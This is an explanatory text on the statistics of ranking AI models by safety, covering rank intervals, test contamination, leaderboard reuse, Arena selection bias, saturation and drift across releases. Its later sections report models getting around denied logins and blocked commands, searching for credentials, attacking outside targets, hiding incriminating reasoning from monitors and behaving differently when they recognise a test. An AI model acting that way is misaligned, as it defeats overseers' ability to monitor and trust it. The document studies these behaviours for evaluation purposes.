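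The stronger guarantee also has to cover errors of direction, where the test finds a real difference but identifies the wrong model as safer. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) provide it in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* by running two one-sided tests on each pair, one for whether the first model is safer and one for whether the second is, and applying Holm's procedure to all the tests. For the five invented models, this means 20 tests instead of 10. The one-sided p-value for U and V is 0.007, which is above the threshold of 0.05/13 (about 0.004) at that step, so the pair is unresolved. The Holm ranges in the table are valid for any one model chosen in advance, but to cover all five models at once, the evaluator has to use the ranges in the last column.

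Another method simulates how large the biggest difference would be by chance, accounting for the dependence between comparisons. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for this. With five equally precise, unpaired scores, the method lowers the initial threshold from 2.81 standard errors under Bonferroni's correction to about 2.73. That is still too high to distinguish U from V, whose scores are 2.44 standard errors apart.

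The third question is often the most useful for safety. A regulator who wants to inspect the least safe of the five models has only one candidate, X, while a buyer who wants the safest has two, T and U. The set of candidates can be much larger than the number of places to fill. Mogstad and colleagues ranked five American districts by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. Only one district could be first, but four could be among the top two, because the estimate for one of them was very imprecise.

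### League tables of schools and hospitals

Governments published rankings of schools and hospitals long before anyone ranked language models. In 1996, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in *League Tables and Their Limitations* that such rankings needed measures of uncertainty. Rising (2021) observes that rankings still usually show only the order of the estimates, which can vastly overstate how certain that order is.

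Rankings can influence important decisions even when the order is mostly noise. In an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers offered low-income families help moving to neighbourhoods in the top third for children's estimated upward mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood's place in the top third might reflect only statistical error, so the estimates alone couldn't establish that moving there would help. A company that shortlists the top third of AI models by safety score also risks choosing models that rank highly only because of statistical error.

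Mogstad and colleagues also analysed PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and found narrow rank ranges for countries at the top and bottom. Ranges were also narrow for the 50 most populous American commuting zones, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every zone or divided the country into smaller areas. Adding models to a safety ranking can also make it less informative, especially if the new ones have similar failure rates or small tests.

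Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed using resampling methods such as the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of ranks, and the PISA reports have used resampling to give each country a range of ranks. To apply the bootstrap to AI models, the evaluator ranks them in each resample and keeps the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This method fails when several models are equal or nearly equal. If 10 models are tied, one of them will still rank first in the original sample by luck. Every resample is drawn from that sample, so the same model keeps ranking near the top and its range seldom includes the lower ranks.

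Foucart and colleagues simulated groups of equally good algorithms and counted how often each method wrongly narrowed at least one rank range. The bootstrap made this error in about 30% of simulations with five algorithms and more than 90% with ten. Methods based on pairwise tests kept the error rate within the 5% target.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, ran a larger simulation with 10 or 30 models and aimed for coverage of 90% to 98%. They counted a tied model as covered only if its range included every position in the tie, so a model tied for places 3 to 6 needed a range that included all four. When some models were tied, the bootstrap ranges covered the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, while their method, based on Holm's procedure, did so 98% of the time. Without ties, coverage was 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for the Holm-based ranges.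 The Holm-based ranges are therefore wider than necessary when all the models differ, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether they do.

The method was also applied to 45 models from 2025 on Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the one they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model with a single possible rank, first place. OpenAI's o3 came second but could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the seven models in places 2 to 8 all had overlapping ranges. About half of the 45 ranges matched those Arena published, and most of the others were wider. These rankings measure preference, not safety, but a safety leaderboard with scores this close together would also have overlapping ranges.

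### Ranks on new subjects and new hazards

Rank ranges also depend on which cases the evaluator wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini studied this with 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt, which gave 570,000 scored answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model's range shrank to a single rank. The resulting order applies only to the subjects, questions and wordings they used, even though it looks certain.

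They then treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider population of subjects. The average scores stayed the same, but the rank ranges now overlapped, and three different models could have been in fourth place. Treating the wordings as the sample instead gave nearly certain ranks again, even with only 57 wordings. Differences between subjects therefore mattered much more than differences between wordings.

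An evaluator ranking models by safety has to decide whether to treat the hazard categories as fixed or as a sample from a wider set. If a buyer cares only about the 12 hazards in AILuminate, the evaluator can treat them as fixed and gain precision by adding prompts. If the buyer wants to know which model would be safer on untested hazards, the evaluator has only 12 observations per pair of models, one per hazard, and adding prompts about the same hazards won't help much.

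A buyer may also want to know how a model would rank on one new hazard, which can be very different from its average rank. Neuhof and Benjamini predict a range for this rank by calculating the model's rank range on each task (here, each hazard), sorting the lower ends and the upper ends, and cutting off a share of the extremes on each side. With 12 hazards and a 95% rank range for each, their method can guarantee at most about 80% coverage without giving every model the full range of ranks. They used a guarantee of only 45% in their own examples. Even that guarantee requires the new hazard to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful for a kind of misuse that only became possible with more capable models.

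The order can change within one test as well. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used about 55,000 human comparisons to see how the ranking of five models varied with prompt length. As prompts got longer, the estimated order changed and the rank ranges widened until the data no longer supported a clear order among several models. The method then leaves those models unranked instead of breaking the tie arbitrarily.

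Evaluators can make rankings more useful by ignoring differences too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a gap of more than 2 percentage points on MMLU, the ranges overlapped even when they treated all 570,000 answers as independent. On a safety test, evaluators using that margin would treat T and U as equivalent to models that never fail.

They also tried ranking the models without the 27 subjects on which nearly all of them were tied. They reserved 30% of the allowed error for choosing the subjects, because otherwise the choice would have made the final ranges too narrow. Dropping tied categories would be riskier in a safety ranking. All the models might be tied on biological weapons because they all refuse to help or because they all help, and a ranking that dropped the category would be the same in both cases.

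## What happens when a test is used again and again

A confidence interval for a failure rate or a rank is valid only if the test cases are a random sample that had no influence on the model. Popular tests often don't meet this condition. Developers may have trained the model on the test cases or against the same attackers, or used earlier scores to decide which version to release.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5%, but 40% of a 500-case test has leaked into its training data and the model always handles those cases safely. It will fail about 15 of the other 300 cases, for an observed rate of 3%. The exact 95% interval is 1.7% to 4.9%, which excludes the true rate. A 5,000-case test with the same share of leaked cases would give a narrower interval of about 2.5% to 3.5%, which also excludes the true rate.

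### How a test loses its independence

| What happened | Effect on the interval | Would new cases from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases were in the training data | Misplaced | Yes |
| The developer trained against the test's attackers or judge | Misplaced | No |
| The developer published the best of many variants | Misplaced and too narrow | Yes |
| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Misplaced | No |

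Contamination, the presence of test cases in training data, can happen by accident. LMArena, which runs the chatbot-ranking site Arena, notes that fixed benchmarks are prone to it because developers train on most of the data on the internet.

Training against a test's attackers is harder to detect. If a program writes the jailbreak prompts and the developer uses the same program in training, every new prompt will resemble ones the model has already learned to refuse. The interval may be right for that attacker and far too low for others. Training against the test's judge can teach a model to write harmful responses that the judge marks as safe. If this halves the share of real failures that the judge catches, the recorded failure rate also halves (ignoring false alarms), even if the model is no safer.

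When only the best of many variants is published, its score is too good on average, as with the winner of any ranking. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, is also too narrow. With 27 variants, Bonferroni's correction would extend it to 3.1 standard errors on each side to cover the true rate of whichever variant comes out best.

### Learning from scores alone

A developer can overfit to a test without ever seeing the cases. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, in which participants predict hidden yes-or-no answers and the organiser tells them their score:

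1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random sheets, the final submission would score about 58%, with a standard interval of roughly 56% to 59%, but its accuracy on new questions would be 50%. Picking the best of the 500 random sheets would give a score of only about 52%, so using the scores to build a new submission inflates the score much more than selection alone.

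*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how much data an evaluator needs to answer m questions accurately from one sample. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of m, so going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles it. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the evaluator reports exact averages, the required size can grow in proportion to m, so the same increase in questions can require 100 times as much data.

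Their remedy is to add random noise to the answers, a method borrowed from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what an analyst learns. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual cases can't tailor a model to them. With independent noise on each answer, the required sample grows roughly with the square root of m. More elaborate methods need far less data but too much computation to be practical.

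*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable test called Thresholdout. The analyst develops a model on training data, and the algorithm compares the model's score there with its score on the hidden test. If the two scores are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden-test score with random noise added. An analyst who rarely overfits therefore learns very little about the hidden cases and can keep using them for a very long time.

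### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's own solution is simpler because it tracks only the best result so far. Applied to failure rates, it works like this:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 1 percentage point.
2. Calculate the failure rate of each new submission on the hidden cases.
3. If it is more than η below the best published rate, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the previous best rate again.

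Participants learn something new only when they make a clear improvement, which can't happen more than about 1/η times. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could have led them to, and the test only has to be large enough to be accurate for all of those. After k submissions on n cases, the probability that the published rate differs from the lowest true rate by more than ε + η is at most

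exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen step, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If a leaderboard publishes exact scores, the error can grow like √(k/n), which is much larger when there are many submissions. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee is weak at the scale that matters for safety. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 34,000 cases for accuracy within 10 percentage points and about 40 million for accuracy within 1 point. The algorithm did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by requiring an improvement of one standard error in a paired comparison. Under an attack like the one above, its bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions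 to a competition run by the company Kaggle, it produced almost the same ranking as exact scores did.

The Ladder hides regressions, which is a serious drawback for safety evaluators. If a new version of a model fails twice as often as the old one, the algorithm repeats the old version's rate. It also assumes that each participant uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that when a participant has M accounts, the Ladder's 2015 analysis requires about M times as many cases for the same accuracy. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder causes severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder only limits what developers learn from scores, so it does nothing about leaked cases, training against the same attackers or models that recognise the test.

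### The dispute over Arena

Arena converts users' votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of Arena's head-to-head contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10.

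To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for 10 variants in one summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

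LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on the variation assumed between variants. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also says that any provider may test several variants, and that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap.

The criticism stands despite the overlap, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores for equally good models is exploiting this kind of noise. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points, so its standard error was about 11. If the errors were independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. More votes per copy would reduce this excess. But LMArena is right that part of the gain from testing different variants can be real, since some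 may be better than others.

LMArena now marks a model's score as provisional if the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. It removes the label after 2,000 new votes. If LMArena pools these with 3,000 votes from before the release, about 60% of the selection bias will remain when the label is removed. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many private variants a developer can test at once, such as three.

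They also trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training, and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts where a language model judges the answers. The win rate against Llama was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% at the highest share. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result may not carry over to Arena itself. But it shows that training on the same kind of prompts as a test can double a model's score on that test without improving its performance elsewhere.

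Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0045. With Bonferroni's correction, this lead would remain significant for up to 11 variants (0.05/0.0045). Variants of one model tend to make the same errors, so trying several is less likely to produce a high score by luck. Allowing for this raises the limit to between 13 and 17 variants, which is still below the 27 that Meta tested on Arena.

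Selection seldom determined whether a lead was significant, however. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models, and 391 were not significant even without a correction for hidden variants. Their method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who used each score to design the next variant.

### Why rankings often survived reuse

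Evidence from image recognition suggests that heavily used benchmarks can still rank models reliably. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

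They divided the gap between the old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old distribution) + (true rate on old distribution − true rate on new distribution) + (true rate on new distribution − new score)

The first bracket is overfitting to the old cases, the second is a difference between the two distributions, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. They should have lost more if overfitting were the main cause, because their designers had more opportunity to tune them to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

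*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores every submission on two hidden sets of cases but reveals only one of the scores until the competition ends. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The exceptions were mostly competitions whose test sets were very small or weren't random samples of the same data. Blum and Hardt offer a partial explanation: competitors who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

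These findings are only partly reassuring for safety tests. Many safety tests resemble the Kaggle exceptions, because they are small or draw their cases from a few attack methods. Kaggle's participants also couldn't see the hidden answers, whereas safety developers can often train on public prompts or against the same attackers. If one developer does this and another doesn't, only the first developer's risk estimate is biased by it.

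Failure rates can also change a lot while the ranking stays the same. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5% on the new images, and an older model's rose from 11.5% to 22.5%. If a safety test behaved this way, a buyer looking for the safest model would still choose correctly, but a regulator with a cap of 2.5% would approve a model that fails 4.5% of new cases. The findings therefore apply best to a large, private safety test used only to rank models.

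### Private cases, new cases and held-out attackers

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark cases private and runs public competitions to find new attacks. It has held 19 since September 2024. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November, participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Keeping test cases private prevents them from accidentally entering a model's training data from the web, but an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the prompts there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models can collect all the prompts that Arena sends them. Evaluators may therefore need contracts that limit what developers do with the prompts from a private test.

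New cases solve this problem only if they differ from the old ones. About 7% of the prompts Singh and colleagues received from Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. New cases also don't help if they come from an attacker the developer trained against, so some evaluators use held-out attackers, which played no part in training.

In GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak test, attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This is better than testing only with familiar attackers, but readers need separate results for the two halves because an average can hide a large difference. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If half of those requests came from an attacker not used in training, Astra's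 failure rate on that half could be between 0% and 17%.

The fixed test has another bias, which a held-out attacker doesn't remove. OpenAI instructed the attackers to break earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompts chosen because old models fail on them tend to exaggerate the new model's advantage. A fairer comparison would include attacks developed against Astra with the same effort.

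OpenAI also used held-out attackers that adapt over several messages, and says they were quite different from the ones in training. It built some alignment tests after Astra's training finished. One checks whether a model looks for a way around warnings such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on these cases, though its training may have covered similar situations. Such tests and attackers stay independent only until the developer uses the results to improve the next model.

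### When models recognise the test

Even a new test with an unfamiliar attacker can mislead if the model recognises that it is a test. The observed failure rate is then a mixture:

observed rate = r × rate when the model recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

Suppose two models both fail 10% of the time when they treat a situation as real, and never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 10% of the test cases and the other 40%, their observed failure rates will be 9% and 6%. With 2,000 cases each, the difference would be statistically significant, although the models are equally safe in real use.

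OpenAI measured how often the models recognised a test by looking for signs of this in their written reasoning. It had both models redo 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, so Astra had 53% fewer flags. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra had about 57% fewer.

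Test recognition that appears in the written reasoning is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. The lead would disappear if the roughly 5,200 runs in which Astra suspected a test had produced 39 more flags, but that would be a rate of 0.75%, about 11 times the rate in its other runs. However, a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

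Recognition was far more common in Apollo Research's tests, also reported in OpenAI's system card. At the second-highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. If a model behaves safely in every run it recognises as a test, and nothing is known about how it would have behaved otherwise, an r of 41.1% raises the top of the identification range by 41.1 percentage points. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI says that results affected by reasoning about graders or monitors can be treated much like results from contaminated tests.

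Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger in real use. But the institute noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The institute was running further experiments on how much believing an environment is simulated affects Astra's behaviour.

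## Measuring progress from one model version to the next

Developers usually show that a new model is safer by comparing it with the one it replaces. This comparison can mislead even if neither model has trained on the test or recognises it, because developers often choose test cases based on where the old model failed.

### Tests built from the old model's failures

Suppose an old and a new model each fail 5% of the same 10,000 prompts. Each model always fails its own 500 prompts and never fails the rest. The two sets of 500 are random, so about 25 prompts are in both:

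| | New model safe | New model failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 9,025 | 475 |
| **Old model failed** | 475 | 25 |

The models are equally safe, but developers have good reason to collect the old model's failures because they want to fix them. A test made from these 500 failures would contain only the bottom row of the table. The old model fails 100% of this test and the new model fails 5%. The exact 95% intervals are far apart, at 99.3% to 100% and 3.3% to 7.3%, so the new model looks far safer.

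The test leaves out the 475 prompts that only the new model fails. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old model look safer instead. If the new model failed a random 10% of all the prompts, it would be twice as dangerous as the old one, but it would fail only about 50 of the 500 prompts that the old model failed and so appear ten times safer.

The bias is smaller when the models share many of their failures or when failures are partly random. If each model failed every prompt 5% of the time, the old model would fail only about 5% of the prompts it failed the first time on a second run. Developers should therefore rerun the old model instead of counting the failures that put the prompts in the test. Rerunning removes only the effect of luck, so when failures are consistent, as in the table, the old model will again fail 100% of the prompts.

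A test that pooled both models' failures would be fair, since each model would fail 500 of the 975 distinct prompts. But developers would have to search equally hard for both models' failures. That is difficult before a release, because users have had months to find the old model's weaknesses and only testers have tried the new one.

### How this affects GPT-6 Astra's results

GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak test resembles this example, because OpenAI aimed its prompts at earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports these refusal rates, with 95% intervals:

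| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

OpenAI cautions that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic. Part of Astra's gain is probably real, since OpenAI changed Astra's training to resist jailbreaks and took half the prompts from a held-out attacker. But the intervals don't show how large that part is, because a model as weak as the older ones, but with different weaknesses, could also have scored well. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, found some that produced help with writing software exploits, and then added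 countermeasures.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the launch, also cites regression testing, which checks whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods work on Astra. Such testing can show whether an old weakness has returned, but it is another test built from older models' failures.

OpenAI's production benchmarks contain difficult conversations based on real use, built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable because its policies, judges and data change. It includes older models' scores to show relative performance, but choosing cases that existing models handled imperfectly can distort that comparison too.

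The distortion seems to be smaller here than in the jailbreak test. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the production benchmarks. If the choice of cases gave every new model a large advantage, GPT-6 Sol should have done much better, unless it had become less safe in other ways.

### Tests built after training and simulated use

In one of the alignment tests OpenAI built after Astra's training, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe and told the tested model not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did.

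Designers of such tests may still choose situations where they know older models misbehave. OpenAI developed the honeypot test after earlier models misbehaved in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and Astra passed it without an attack. OpenAI also repeatedly revised a test with a simulated message board to provoke agents into following improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If the designers revised the test until Sol misbehaved, that gap is partly a result of the design.

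The simulation with past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff has less of this problem, because OpenAI selected tasks in which a model had used a tool and the files were recoverable, rather than tasks that Sol had failed. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models produce that turn again. If the monitoring program's flags are independent, Astra's 53% reduction in serious misbehaviour has a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. The same method gave GPT-6 Sol 36% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of about 6% to 57%.

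Some of Astra's reduction could be because it includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitor relies on. Ignoring false alarms, Astra would be no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol if the monitor were 2.1 times as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Sol as by Astra. The overall figure also combines changes in different directions. Minor flags fell from 19.5% to 13.6% of tasks, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

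### Saturation

A test is saturated when models' scores are so close to 0% or 100% that it can no longer distinguish between them. Detecting that a failure rate has halved takes many more test cases when failures are rare. In an unpaired comparison, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about 430 cases per model if the rate falls from 10% to 5%, 4,700 if it falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 47,000 if it falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

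Scores on tests built from old failures can rise from very low to very high in a single release. The previous model failed almost all of the high-risk biology prompts, but Astra passed almost all of them, so the next model can improve by at most 2.7 percentage points. OpenAI has also retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, because recent models pass nearly all the cases.

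Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 and two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, each responded safely to all 300 harmful election-related requests. By the rule of three, this shows only that each model's failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 more than one time in five. In a further test of 120 longer conversations about elections, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.8 90%.

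Scores from before and after a saturated test is replaced can't be compared directly. Anthropic measures whether models with reduced safety training can run an influence campaign on simulated social media, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that Opus 4.8 scored 73.3% for a campaign to discourage voting. In July, Anthropic made the test harder and changed the scale. It ran both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on the new version, and Opus 5 scored 23.5 out of 32 (73.4%), while Opus 4.8 scored 21.0 (66%). Comparing Opus 5's percentage with the June score for Opus 4.8 would have hidden this difference.

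The new version also reversed the order of two older models. Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Mythos 5 in the June version of the voting campaign (73.3% to 67.1%) but scored lower in July (21.0 to 24.0). Anthropic ran each model only a few times, so chance may explain part of the reversal. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the new version as apparently saturated already and classed the result as inconclusive, partly for that reason.

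### How small regressions add up

A non-inferiority margin limits how much worse each release can be than the one before, but not how much worse the model can get over several releases. If a model fails 2% of cases and the margin is 1 percentage point, the fifth release after it can fail 7% even if every release passes its check.

Regressions that are too small to detect individually can also accumulate, even when developers allow none. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points per release, from 2.0% to 4.5% after five releases, and developers test each model on 2,000 cases. An unpaired comparison of each release with the previous one has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Comparing the fifth release with the original would detect the total increase more than 99% of the time.

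Anthropic's results on single harmful requests may show a small drift of this kind. The June and July cards give the following rates for models without a system prompt, in order of release:

| Model | Harmful requests: unsafe responses | Harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% (± 0.13) | 0.35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (± 0.20) | 0.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% (± 0.15) | 0.59% |
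| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 0.09% |

No step is larger than 0.44 points, so each would pass a check with a 1-point margin. Over three releases, however, the failure rate rose by 1.12 points, or 44%. The margin of error on the total increase is about 0.2 points if the ± figures are 95% margins. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on its safety evaluations overall, but slightly below recent models on this one. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

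However, these models are not successive versions of one product, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a higher rate than any of them (4.14%). Part of the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may also come from reducing needless refusals. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lower score mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that tried to reduce harm but gave too much detail. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are much closer, at 1.21% and 1.46%.

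Comparing a model only with a recent release can hide drift. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, so readers also need to know how Opus 4.8 compared with earlier models. A single comparison can also make a model look worse. On OpenAI's test of cybersecurity conversations from real use, GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% for safety, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% and Astra scored 97.0%. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol but better than GPT-5.5.

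### Designing a series that shows progress

A developer can avoid most of these problems by doing four things at each release:

1. Rerun the old and new models together on a fixed, private set of anchor cases.
2. Run both models on fresh cases chosen without reference to either model's results.
3. Compare the new model with a fixed baseline model as well as the previous release.
4. Publish the whole series, with a range for each change.

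Rerunning matters because a published score can go out of date within weeks. In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious coding requests. In July, it gave the same model's rate as 89.42% and attributed changes in older models' scores to updates of the test. Opus 5 scored 89.00%, which is about 6 points below Opus 4.8's June score but only 0.4 points below its July score. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 had the same scores in both months, so it is unclear whether the updates affected every model's score.

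OpenAI slightly updated several alignment tests less than three weeks after Astra's release. On one test, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%. Another test checks whether a model admits that its search tool is broken. Sol failed the original version ten times as often as Astra, but OpenAI later reported failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, which is about 49 times as often. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A developer who wants a continuous series of results has to keep the exact model version it first tested.

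A benchmark's test cases can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic reported that attackers had a 20.0% chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI later reported 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic's version had 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's had 1,810 and included attacks from the second quarter.

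Fresh cases show whether developers have overfitted to the anchor cases. If a new model is 3 points better than the old one on the anchors but no better on fresh cases from the same source, the improvement probably doesn't extend beyond the anchors. Fresh cases can be difficult, as long as the evaluator chooses them by topic or type of attack and not by how either model responded.

The baseline model also has to remain available. Anthropic left Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of two new tests in June because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive.

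Suppose an invented developer runs four versions of a model on the same 4,000 anchor cases. With unpaired 95% intervals, the series looks like this:

| Version | Failures | Change from previous version (points) | Change from version 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 (3.0%) | – | – |
| 2 | 128 (3.2%) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |
| 3 | 140 (3.5%) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.5 (−0.3 to +1.3) |
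| 4 | 156 (3.9%) | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) | +0.9 (+0.1 to +1.7) |

Version 4 is measurably worse than version 1, even though no version is measurably worse than the one before it. A straight line through the four failure rates rises by 0.3 points per release, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.55. Paired comparisons would usually narrow these ranges. The developer should choose the baseline before seeing the results. Choosing the version with the lowest observed failure rate would make later versions look worse than they are, because that rate is probably low partly by chance.

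### A partial example from 2026

The Claude Sonnet 5 system card follows part of this design. Anthropic reran older models on its harmful-request tests and reported their results with margins of error. It also published results on both Agent Red Teaming, a nearly saturated prompt-injection test, and its replacement, the Gray Swan benchmark, before dropping the older test in July. Readers can therefore compare the same models on both tests.

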